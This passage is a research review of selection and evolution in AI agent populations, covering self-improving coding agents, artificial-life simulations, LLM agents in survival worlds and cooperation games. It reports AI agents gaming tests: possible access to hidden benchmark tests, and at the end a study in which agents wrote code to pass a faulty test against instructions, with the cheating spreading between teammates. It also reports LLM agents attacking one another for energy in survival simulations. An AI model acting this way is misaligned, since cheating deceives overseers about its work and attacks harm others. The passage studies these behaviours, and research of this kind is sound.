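| No archive: parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive lowered the SWE-bench score by 27 percentage points, but not all of that loss comes from losing diversity. Always returning to the best agent so far, which requires only a backup copy, recovers 16.7 of those points. The remaining 10.3 come from also selecting weaker agents as parents. Weaker agents mattered in the main run, where the final agent's lineage included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

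These differences are only suggestive. The full method averaged 40.7% on Polyglot over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give only one score for each reduced version. The versions without an archive or without self-modification also cost about $10,000 each to run, less than half as much as the full method.

The improvements on SWE-bench carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the evolved agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. Those on Polyglot hardly carried over, with gains of little more than one percentage point on two other models.

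Another concern is that the model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's hidden tests. The researchers checked the agents' code and logs by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised answers. Benchmark quality matters more as the search grows. Lo and Zhao prove that, in their model, generating more variants under a wrong evaluation target only speeds up convergence on the wrong behaviour.

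A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead selects agents by the productivity of their whole lineage, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This could help preserve stepping stones, because an agent with a low score may still have excellent descendants.

### How open-ended are these methods?

In all these systems, people decided what could change and what counted as success. POET's designers set maximum values for every obstacle, and they acknowledge that a run can "max out" the difficulty. *TerraLingua* also objects that POET still optimises for a goal fixed in advance, completing tasks. AlphaStar's agents could only get better at StarCraft. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their own tools but not the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Such limits do not rule out continued novelty, but they confine it to one domain, so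 POET could only produce better walkers however long it ran.

The mutation operator also limits variety. An archive can preserve only the structures that the operator produces, and language models tend to return to the same program structures even without selection. Gurkan and colleagues tried 50 differently worded instructions, which changed the speed of convergence but did not prevent it. Most of the remaining variation consisted of small substitutions within the same template, such as "left" for "right".

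Feeding a model its own past results can make convergence worse. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) examines OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two systems that show a language model its earlier programs and ask for better ones. The model's weights never change, so a misleading idea can keep coming back through the prompt. In a test with a small model, both systems did worse than the same model without evolutionary search. The proposed remedy is to train the model during the search.

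Experiments cannot confirm that a system meets the stricter definitions of open-endedness. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) requires an open-ended system to keep changing its own evolutionary mechanism and to have a capacity to adapt that grows without limit. A finite run cannot establish the second condition, and can show at most that the population was still producing new behaviour when the run ended. The survey also finds that gains shrink as evolution approaches a plateau, and suggests that changing the mechanism could help get past it. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes part of the mechanism changeable by letting agents edit the procedure that generates new agents, while keeping the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

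Limited compute also forces every method to restrict what it keeps or which agents reproduce. POET removes its oldest courses, and MAP-Elites discards all but one agent per cell. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working agent and gives nearly all of them some chance of becoming a parent, but an agent may never be chosen. With a 1% chance in each of 80 draws, it has a 45% probability of never being a parent. Storing an agent costs almost nothing, whereas testing a new one on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. An archive therefore reduces competition for storage, but agents still compete for the few chances to produce offspring.

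## What happens when agents must gather energy to survive and reproduce?

Some researchers build simulated worlds in which agents use up energy, die when they run out and reproduce when they have enough to spare. The researchers set no score, so fitness is whatever helps an agent gather resources, survive and leave offspring. These worlds differ from the energy-based optimisation systems described earlier because agents get no reward for solving a problem that people have set. Designers still influence the outcome, because they choose what counts as food, how much energy it takes to produce a child and what an agent can sense.

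When agents must gather energy to survive and reproduce, selection occurs only if they differ in traits that their offspring inherit. Agents can forage, fight and multiply without such differences.

### Tierra

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a population of small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their raw material. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, one routine shares out processor time evenly, and another, the "reaper", makes room for new programs by removing the oldest or most error-prone ones. A program that copies itself quickly leaves more descendants before the reaper removes it.

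The first program had 80 instructions, and shorter ones soon appeared. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, describes programs that had lost almost half of their code and ran their neighbours' copy of the missing part. These parasites could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had about half as much code to copy. This evidence for selection is unusually direct because researchers can read a parasite's code and see why it copies faster.

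In Tierra, parasites need hosts nearby, so their fitness falls when hosts become rare. Hosts that were immune to the parasites later became more common. *Ecological Evolution* (Ray, 1996) also reports cooperation and cheating, and attributes all these adaptations to other programs making up much of each program's environment. However, Tierra eventually stops producing new forms.

### Population sizes that follow success

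In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) made the size of local populations depend on how well agents did. They named the method after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that higher incomes lead to population growth.

The agents live on separate "islands", each with its own copy of the same game. All agents of one "species" share a neural network, which is trained by reinforcement learning on their combined experience. After each game, the method shifts each species' agents toward the islands where that species earned high rewards. The total number of agents is constant, so one island's population can grow only if another's shrinks. In one game, 960 agents share 60 islands, an average of 16 per island.

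Crowding can lead agents to explore. In a game called Clamity, agents start as swimming larvae and can settle at any time to grow a shell and filter food. They lose feeding time with every step they delay, but much richer sites lie out of sight, more than ten steps away. Agents trained alone settled immediately, and a curiosity bonus did not consistently get them to the richer sites. When many agents start together, those whose shells touch collect no food, so agents learn to swim away from the crowd, and some discover the richer sites. After training in groups, agents swam to these sites even when they played alone.

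Agents in a constant population of 32 per island also discovered the rich sites, but apparently less consistently, and they later went back to settling immediately. Crowding alone was therefore enough for agents to discover the sites, though changing population sizes seem to have made this more reliable.

The method borrows its vocabulary from evolution, but no species can displace another because each always has the same total number of agents. All changes in the networks come from learning. Leibo and colleagues therefore describe the changes in population size as a model of migration.

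### An ecology of neural networks

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) let behaviour change only through births and deaths, without learning. Each agent is a neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights, which stay fixed for life. A child receives a copy of its single parent's weights with a small random number added to each. The first agents have random weights and therefore no skills. The largest worlds had over a million grid cells and more than 60,000 agents.

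Agents need energy, water and biomass. Every action uses some energy and water. The water flows back to the nearest sea or lake, while the energy disappears and new energy slowly grows on uneaten biomass. Each agent's body contains a fixed amount of biomass, so a parent must collect that much extra before it can have a child. The total biomass is constant, which limits how many agents can exist at once. Agents lose health when they use more of a resource than they have or are attacked, and old age eventually kills them. A dead agent leaves its resources where it died, so an attacker can eat what its victim was carrying.

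Researchers do not set the carrying capacity directly. In one world, populations that began with anywhere from 128 to 8,192 agents reached a similar size within 50,000 steps. The initial supply of biomass mattered more than the initial number of agents. Raising the share of cells that started with biomass from one in 16 to one in two increased the average peak population from about 1,600 to 5,400. Population sizes do not always settle, and Leibo and colleagues mention a simulation in which they oscillated.

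### How agents learned to return to the sea

The clearest new behaviour appeared in a world of sea and beach. Agents without a sense of direction sometimes wandered ashore, could not find their way back and died. Their bodies carried biomass from the sea to the land until the sea could no longer support a large population. In one typical run, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

The researchers gave other agents a compass that showed which way they were facing. Many of these also died ashore at first. But after about 150,000 steps in one run, some began to walk inland, eat and return to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population survived for the full 2 million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour "mining" and count it as occurring when uneaten biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak.

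| World size, in cells | Agents at the start | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 runs | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
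| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs per size is a small sample, but a larger set of 192 runs showed the same trend. Populations in worlds of 512 × 512 cells went extinct at about one twenty-fifth the rate of those in worlds of 128 × 128 cells, and discovered mining at six times the rate.

Bejjani and colleagues argue that large worlds work differently from small ones, beyond averaging out chance. They compared four large worlds, 16 medium ones and 64 small ones, with the same total area and number of starting agents in each group. Mining appeared in all the large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but did not appear reliably in the small ones.

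Much of this difference may arise because a useful mutation can spread throughout a large world, whereas each separate small world has to produce its own. If mining had a 20% chance of appearing in a small world in time, it would have a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of 16 such regions joined together. The researchers mention the greater number of mutations as one cause. They also suggest that successful variants take longer to spread across a large world, which preserves diversity.

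In an ocean world of 512 × 512 cells, populations of sighted agents averaged about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for populations of blind agents. Sighted agents spent less time moving and more time eating. They attacked a third as often, but killed about 75 agents per 100 attacks, compared with 38 for blind agents. The kill rates are hard to compare because blind agents sometimes crowded into corners, where almost any attack hits someone. In a separate test that is easier to interpret, researchers halved the damage from an attack, and agents attacked less often and populations grew. Selection would produce this result if attacking spreads only where it helps agents survive and reproduce.

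### Is this selection?

The indirect evidence for selection is good. The agents could not learn, so any new skill had to come from mutation and differences in which agents reproduced. Mutation added random numbers to the weights that were as likely to be negative as positive, and it seems unlikely to have produced round trips to the beach by itself. Drift is unlikely to produce the same skill in run after run.

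The size of the mutations also mattered. In worlds of 256 × 256 cells, mining appeared in at least three of four runs when the mutations had a standard deviation between 0.006 and about 0.08. Populations died out at 0.003, where children hardly differed from their parents, and at 0.3, where they differed too much. The result at 0.3 fits the idea that selection needs heredity, but it is not a clean test, because mutations that large also damage the networks.

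The study has no neutral control like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used in their simulated markets. Such a control is harder to build when deaths result from behaviour. One option would be to record when births and deaths happen in a normal run, then repeat that schedule in a second population, choosing at random which agents reproduce and which die. Agents in the second population would have to be immune to hunger and attacks, or selection by removal would continue. Tracing the miners' ancestry could also show whether mining spread from a few lineages or arose many times.

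### TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* applies similar constraints to language-model agents. A run starts with 20 agents on a 50 × 50 grid, all using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each begins with 50 units of energy, loses one per step, and dies when it has none left or after 100 steps. Agents can eat, send messages, and give energy to their neighbours or take it from them. Having a child uses 50 units, plus any extra the parent gives it. A founder that lives for 100 steps and has one child therefore needs about 100 units from food or other agents, in addition to its original 50.

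A child inherits eight numbers from its parent. Seven describe its personality, such as how honest, agreeable or dominant it is, and one describes its desire to reproduce. Each number has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount at birth. The numbers appear in the agent's prompt with a short explanation, and all agents share the same model weights.

Agents can also write text artifacts, which remain in the world after their authors die. Others can read, edit, carry or destroy them. The researchers ran eight conditions five times each, for up to 3,000 steps or until the population died out. Six of them show the main differences:

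| Condition | What differs from the standard condition | Average duration, in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Scarce food, one step of history, freedom to choose any goal | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No motivation | The prompt contains only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Creative | The prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.6 |
| Long memory | Agents see 20 steps of history | 755 | 2.8 |
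| Abundance | Plentiful food and 20 steps of history | 419 | 3.7 |
| Unreadable artifacts | Agents can write artifacts but cannot read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |

The creative populations died out because their agents neglected food and reproduction. They had only about one recorded birth for every 55 agents, so the populations ended roughly when the founders reached their maximum age. Plentiful food did not help populations last. The abundance condition differs from the long-memory condition only in its food supply, yet its populations died out sooner on average. They were also more aggressive than those in the standard condition. With five runs per condition, though, only the largest differences in how long populations lasted are convincing.

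None of these comparisons tests for selection, because they show how the same model behaves under different rules, not which traits spread within one population. *TerraLingua* does meet the three conditions for selection, and there was enough time for selection to occur. Agents live for at most 100 steps, so a population that lasts 1,671 steps spans at least 17 successive lifespans.

Selection should strengthen the desire to reproduce, unless agents that want many children starve. The published analysis does not test this prediction, because it covers how long populations last and their behaviour, communities and artifacts, but does not track inherited traits across generations. Other researchers could test it using the public data, though they would also have to run a neutral control.

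### Inheritance through artifacts

An agent in this world can influence later generations through its children or through its writing, and the two routes work differently.

| | Through agents | Through artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| What passes on | Eight trait values | Text |
| Source | One parent | Any number of earlier artifacts, by any authors |
| Timing | At birth | Whenever an agent draws on an earlier artifact |
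| How it changes | Random numbers | Rewriting by a language model |
| When a lineage ends | The last descendant dies | No agent can read or remember the text any more |

An agent that leaves many descendants may leave no influential texts, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose that one agent has three children and writes nothing, while another dies childless but leaves a food map that later agents incorporate into five guides. The Price equation can describe both the population of agents and the population of texts, but fitness must be measured by descendants in the first and by derived texts in the second. In a related distinction, *TerraLingua* calls the evolution of personality "extrinsic", because the simulator fixes how variation and selection work, and the evolution of artifacts "intrinsic", because it arises from the agents' interactions.

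Agents built on earlier texts. In one run, an agent left markers to find its way around the grid, and others later used them to navigate and look for food. Other agents combined earlier notes into survival guides and then extended the guides. On average, about 41% of the agents in a community read an artifact made there, compared with 6% of agents outside it.

To measure the length of such chains, the researchers had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, infer which earlier artifacts each new one drew on. The longest chain averaged 175 links in the standard condition, 200 with long memory and 51 when agents could not read artifacts. Agents that could not read artifacts could still repeat what they remembered or had heard in messages, and the model may also have linked texts that were only similar. Only the length beyond 51 links is therefore evidence of inheritance through reading, and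 even that is approximate because the populations lasted for different lengths of time.

Cultural accumulation did not depend on inherited differences between agents. Artifacts scored 0.68 on a measure of textual complexity both in the standard condition and when agents had no personality traits. Cultural accumulation also did not clearly help populations survive. Populations with unreadable artifacts lasted longest on average, which the researchers suggest is because their agents had less information to process. However, these agents also took energy from one another more often and formed smaller, more fragmented communities.

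Long chains also do not prove selection among artifacts. A few texts had many descendants while most had hardly any, but chance can produce such differences, especially because early texts have more time to attract readers. A researcher could test for selection by randomly assigning texts with different content to comparable locations and counting how often agents reuse each one.

### Survival behaviour without inherited differences

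In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) based their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since surpassed by newer ones. Moving uses two units of energy, staying put uses one and reproducing uses 150. The prompts describe the world and the possible actions but include no instruction to survive.

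In an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, agents could reproduce but not attack or share. Their population grew exponentially for 200 steps and hardly any died. The experiment used only this model because unlimited growth made other models too expensive to run. Another experiment allowed attacks and sharing for 1,000 steps but stopped reproduction whenever the population reached 60. Agents running on GPT-4o shared often and sometimes attacked, while those on GPT-4.1-mini tried to reproduce often and shared little.

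The highest attack rates come from a much smaller test, in which two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and both Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%.

The published percentages and standard deviations correspond to six trials per model, so GPT-4o's rate fell from five attacks in six trials to one in six. That difference has a p-value of about 0.08 on a standard test, which suggests that the wording matters but doesn't establish how much.

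None of this is selection, because all agents in a run use the same model and the same kind of prompt, and a child inherits no trait that distinguishes it from other agents. The experiment with exponential growth also had hardly any turnover. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. A mixed population could test for selection. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents shared a world and each child used its parent's model, researchers could see whether the attackers or the sharers became more common.

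Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how hard it was for agents to survive. The title refers to a finding in psychology that performance is best under moderate stress. The study covers 22 runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the six main runs, 16 agents with different strengths, such as speed or charisma, lived on a 9 × 9 grid. Each agent used up some food every turn and died when it had none left.

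| Upkeep per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors, of 16 | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure. But the peak of 29 trades comes from a single run, and the total under extreme pressure (an upkeep of 7) was low partly because the agents died so quickly. While alive, they traded at a higher rate than agents under low pressure (an upkeep of 2), completing 8 trades in 201 actions, or 4%, compared with under 2%.

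Agents in these six runs had no children, so selection could act only by removal within one generation. This would have happened if strong or fast agents survived more often. The study compares trades and attacks but does not compare the strengths of survivors and victims. With one to four survivors per run, chance could explain almost any difference between the two groups.

One further run did include inheritance. Eight agents could propose to have a child and eight could accept or refuse, and children received a mutated average of their parents' strengths. The agents tried to reproduce 17 times and never attacked one another. Pasichnyk attributes the absence of attacks to competition for mates, but this run also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and additional actions. It produced only three children in 40 turns, far too few to separate selection from drift.

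## Does selection favour cooperation among agents?

An agent cooperates when it gives something up to benefit others. Agents in the simulated worlds could share energy or take it from one another, but the experiments with language models did not show whether sharing or taking led to more descendants. Games with known payoffs make the direction of selection easier to work out.

In a public goods game, each of n players has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The pot then doubles and all players share it equally. Everyone ends with 2 units if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does. But a contributed unit returns only 2/n to the giver, so whatever the others do, a player gains 0.5 units by keeping its unit in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64.

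Suppose an operator forms groups at random and copies agents according to their earnings. Keepers earn an average of 1 − 2/n more than givers, so givers lose share at either group size, and faster in the larger groups. Givers can win only if their contributions go mainly to other givers. Let r be the share of givers among a giver's partners minus the share among a keeper's partners, which is zero under random grouping. Givers earn more on average if

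(2/n) · (1 + (n − 1)·r) > 1

This requires r to be above 0.33 in groups of 4 and above 0.49 in groups of 64.

### Users who imitate better earners

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested strategies that language models wrote for such games. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games, 9,216 in total. The model described each strategy in words, then turned it into a program. A game lasts 20 rounds, and the programs can react to how many others cooperated in earlier rounds but not to which ones.

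The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, the users' agents play in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looks at one other user, chosen at random, and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own)))

This is the Fermi rule, where π is a user's earnings on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is the strength of selection, which Willis and colleagues set to 1. A user copies a peer who is 0.2 ahead with a probability of 55%, and one who is 0.2 behind with a probability of 45%. The largest possible lead raises the probability only to 73%. Selection comes from the difference between the probabilities of copying higher and lower earners. A variant that leads by 0.2 and has half the users grows to about 52.5% of users in a generation.

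No agent has to die in this model, because users switch from one variant to another. Mutation also occasionally changes a user's model or attitude. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total and 100% at the best.

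| Game | Group size | Collective users | Most common variant | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | Gemini, collective (43%) | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) | 15% |

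Without selection, mutation would keep the collective share at 50% on average. Selection therefore worked against the collective attitude in five of the six cases and favoured it slightly in the sixth. The 23% welfare in the collective risk game is no better than the 24% scored when nobody contributes. Contributing nothing scores above zero because the worst outcome on this scale is to miss the target narrowly, which wastes everyone's contributions.

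Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, since in some small groups all the users are collective. If half of all users are collective, three random partners are all collective one time in eight, while 63 random partners almost never are. But in the public goods game, chance grouping alone cannot sustain agents that always give, because r is still zero. How the strategies react to one another probably matters too. In a group of four, a single giver is a third of each partner's co-players, so it can keep conditional cooperators cooperating.

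The labels also do not always match how the strategies behave. When the researchers raised β to 4, the collective share in the small common pool groups fell to 12%, but welfare rose to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over, and these preserve the stock well in small groups.

A variant can also lose because its model writes poor code. *Not a Monolith* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons across providers for not separating a model's disposition from its coding ability. Describing the strategy in words first reduces the problem, but the same model still writes the program.

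### One group or many

Large groups made cooperation harder in these simulations, but dividing a population into several small groups can make it easier. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a different collective risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120 units, a fair share of 20 each, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

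All six players face the same risk, so whoever contributes least never earns less than the others. Suppose that p is 0.9, five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18. The group misses its target, and the expected payoff is 2 units for each of the players who gave 20 and 2.2 for the sixth. If this table is the whole population, the sixth player has the highest fitness despite causing the failure.

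Now suppose only one of 30 agents contributes 18. A fair player shares a table with it 5 times in 29 and otherwise keeps 20 units, so the fair player averages 16.9. The low contributor still averages 2.2, so selection strongly favours the fair players.

Huynh and colleagues found this reversal using payoffs from games between the actual models. In a population of six, imitation favoured the model that contributed least and made groups less successful. In a population of 30 with random tables, it favoured a model that contributed exactly the fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. They also used the Fermi rule with β = 1, but measured earnings in units of the game, so a lead of 2 units gives an 88% chance of copying. Studies that use the same β can therefore have very different strengths of selection.

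The models hardly adjusted their behaviour to the game, so selection acted on differences in the habits they already had. Four of the five contributed about the fair share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when there was no risk and giving could only cost them money.

### The donor game of 2024

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment on cooperation with survival and inheritance. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds of a donor game. In each round, a donor chooses how much to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, but donors see what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, and what up to two earlier donors in the chain gave. The six richest agents survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their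 own strategies. This repeats for ten generations.

All the agents in a run used the same model, with five runs per model. Average wealth rose over the generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then crashed, and with GPT-4o wealth declined slightly in all five runs. Two of the five Claude runs also failed. In those two, agents gave 44% and 47% of their units in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation cannot develop below some threshold of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish that.

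These results do not show that selection caused the differences between models. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less so. That pattern suggests mutation bias, which could push donations up or down even if survival were random. There is also some evidence of selection, which favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run but in only two of the best GPT-4o run.

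Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out, and Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral control to their own market experiment for this reason. In the donor game, such a control would keep six agents chosen at random and show their strategies to the newcomers. It would also need to describe these agents as the best performers and give them scores, as the original prompt does, so that newcomers get the same information in both conditions. The agents also knew the rules and were trying to maximise their wealth, so they could have improved by reasoning alone.

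Later studies have mostly tested newer models in other games, so the cause of the 2024 result remains unresolved. They show that cooperation can change greatly between model generations. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 across 25 models. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's.

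### Reciprocity, reputation and punishment

Cooperation can pay when two agents meet repeatedly, because each can respond to what the other did. In the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 points per round if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. A lone defector earns 5 and its partner earns nothing. Two agents that start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 3 points in every round. An agent that always defects against such a partner earns 5 once and 1 from then on. If the game continues after each round with probability w, the cooperative pair does better when

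3 / (1 − w) > 5 + w / (1 − w)

which means when w is above 0.5. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments on both sides of this threshold, with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the game would end after each round.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested repeated games under selection. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which competed in a Moran process with 12 agents. When each attitude started with four agents, aggressive strategies took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected from drift alone. Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Neutral strategies, which also cooperated most of the time, won most often in the other two.

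The advantage nearly disappeared when eight of the twelve agents started as aggressive and 10% of all moves flipped at random. Aggression took over in an average of 65% of runs, close to the 67% that drift would produce. Random errors make it hard to tell a defector from a cooperator whose move went wrong.

GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative result in these two-player games, with cooperation taking over in 70% of runs under one prompt. But the model's selfish strategies dominated two of the games that Willis and colleagues ran in groups of 64. An agent in a pair can withhold help from a partner that exploited it, whereas withholding a contribution from an anonymous group harms everyone in it, including those who contributed.

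Reputation can sustain cooperation even when agents don't meet repeatedly. If a donor knows a recipient's record with probability q, helping only those with good records can resist free-riders when q·b > c, where b is the benefit and c the cost. In the donor game b is 2 and c is 1, so q must exceed 0.5. But agents that help everyone can spread among those that check records, and free-riders can then exploit them. Judging donors partly by whom they refused to help is more robust. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's last gift and nothing about earlier donors, cooperation increased less with Claude and no longer increased with Gemini.

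Under the social norm called stern judging, agents approve of helping those in good standing and of refusing to help those in bad standing, and disapprove of everything else. In the evolutionary model of *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), norms close to stern judging led to the most cooperation. Most of the language models the paper examined judged by less effective norms.

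Agents can also spread reputations by talking. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) let self-interested agents gossip in a donation game in which no pair met twice. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises the result as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation if agents read one another's messages before they decide. Cooperation there depends on how the agents reason, so the result does not show that selection would favour gossip.

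Punishment makes free-riding less rewarding, but punishers give up resources for a benefit that others share, so selection can work against them too. Vallinder and Hughes tested a version of the donor game in which a donor could give up x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units. Average wealth rose with Claude, whose agents punished in 0.06% of encounters, and fell sharply with Gemini, whose agents punished in 14%. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combined punishment that reduces the punisher's own payoff with votes on a shared harvesting norm and information about successful peers. Models still differed in how well they sustained cooperation.

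### Selection between groups

A trait that is at a disadvantage within every group can still spread if groups with more of it grow faster or attract more imitators. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompts evolved towards defection under individual selection but stayed cooperative under group selection.

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, model how strict the separation between groups has to be, but for people using AI rather than for AI agents. "Substitute" users let AI do most of a creative task, while "complement" users take suggestions but do the work themselves. Everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in their group. The model assumes that both kinds of use reduce the typical learning error, α, and the spread of results, β, and that substitution reduces both more.

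If the best person has skill z, a group of N learners has, on average,

mean skill = z − α + 0.577β

best skill = z − α + β(ln N + 0.577)

In one of the paper's scenarios, α is 5 and β is 1 without AI, compared with 4 and 0.95 under complement use and 2.5 and 0.5 under substitute use. Substitute users then end an average of 2.2 points below the person they learned from, compared with 3.5 for complement users, so imitation favours substitution within a group. But in a group of 1,000, the best complement user surpasses the previous best by 3.1 points per generation and the best substitute user by only 1.2, because substitution makes the exceptional results that drive long-term progress rarer.

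Zhong and colleagues modelled people who copy one another's way of using AI by the Fermi rule. In a fully mixed population, using AI as a substitute took over. In one example with 1,000 people in three groups, using it as a complement took over instead, with 85% of encounters reserved for members of the same group. In a broader set of simulations with other settings, that share had to exceed about 90%. Group selection therefore needs strong boundaries between groups, but people must still sometimes learn from other groups for the better practice to spread. The researchers note that the model lacks strong empirical validation.

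### Inherited moral types

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a society of hunter-gatherers in which agents form their own partnerships. Each run starts with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also care about their family. Reciprocal agents help those who share their concern for others, and universal agents help everyone. The agents run on GPT-5-mini and can hunt together, share food, rob, fight and reproduce. Children inherit their parents' type without mutation.

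The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members after 80 steps. Several types could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in only 4 of the 20 runs, compared with 12 for universal agents. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked each other because they saw their own kind as the most dangerous rivals. But part of their disadvantage comes from the experiment's design. Newborns start with little health and usually need food from their parents, and the instructions define selfish agents as giving their young no care.

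Zhou and colleagues also argue that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others, because they do not waste time on judgement or reject allies by mistake. The runs with hidden types fit this explanation, but those with less communication do not fit it well, since reciprocal agents survived more often there.

The study describes no neutral control, and drift is strong when each type starts with only two agents. The largest difference between settings is that kin-focused agents survived in 6 of 8 runs in one and 0 of 4 in another. A standard test gives this difference a p-value of about 0.06. The evidence that selection works against selfish agents is therefore stronger than the evidence about which kind of cooperation wins in which setting.

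### Cheating that spreads without replacement

Behaviour can also spread through a group whose members neither die nor reproduce. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that a correct solution could not pass. The instructions forbade code that targeted the tests. An agent could honestly fail the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

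Agents in teams could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models and two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

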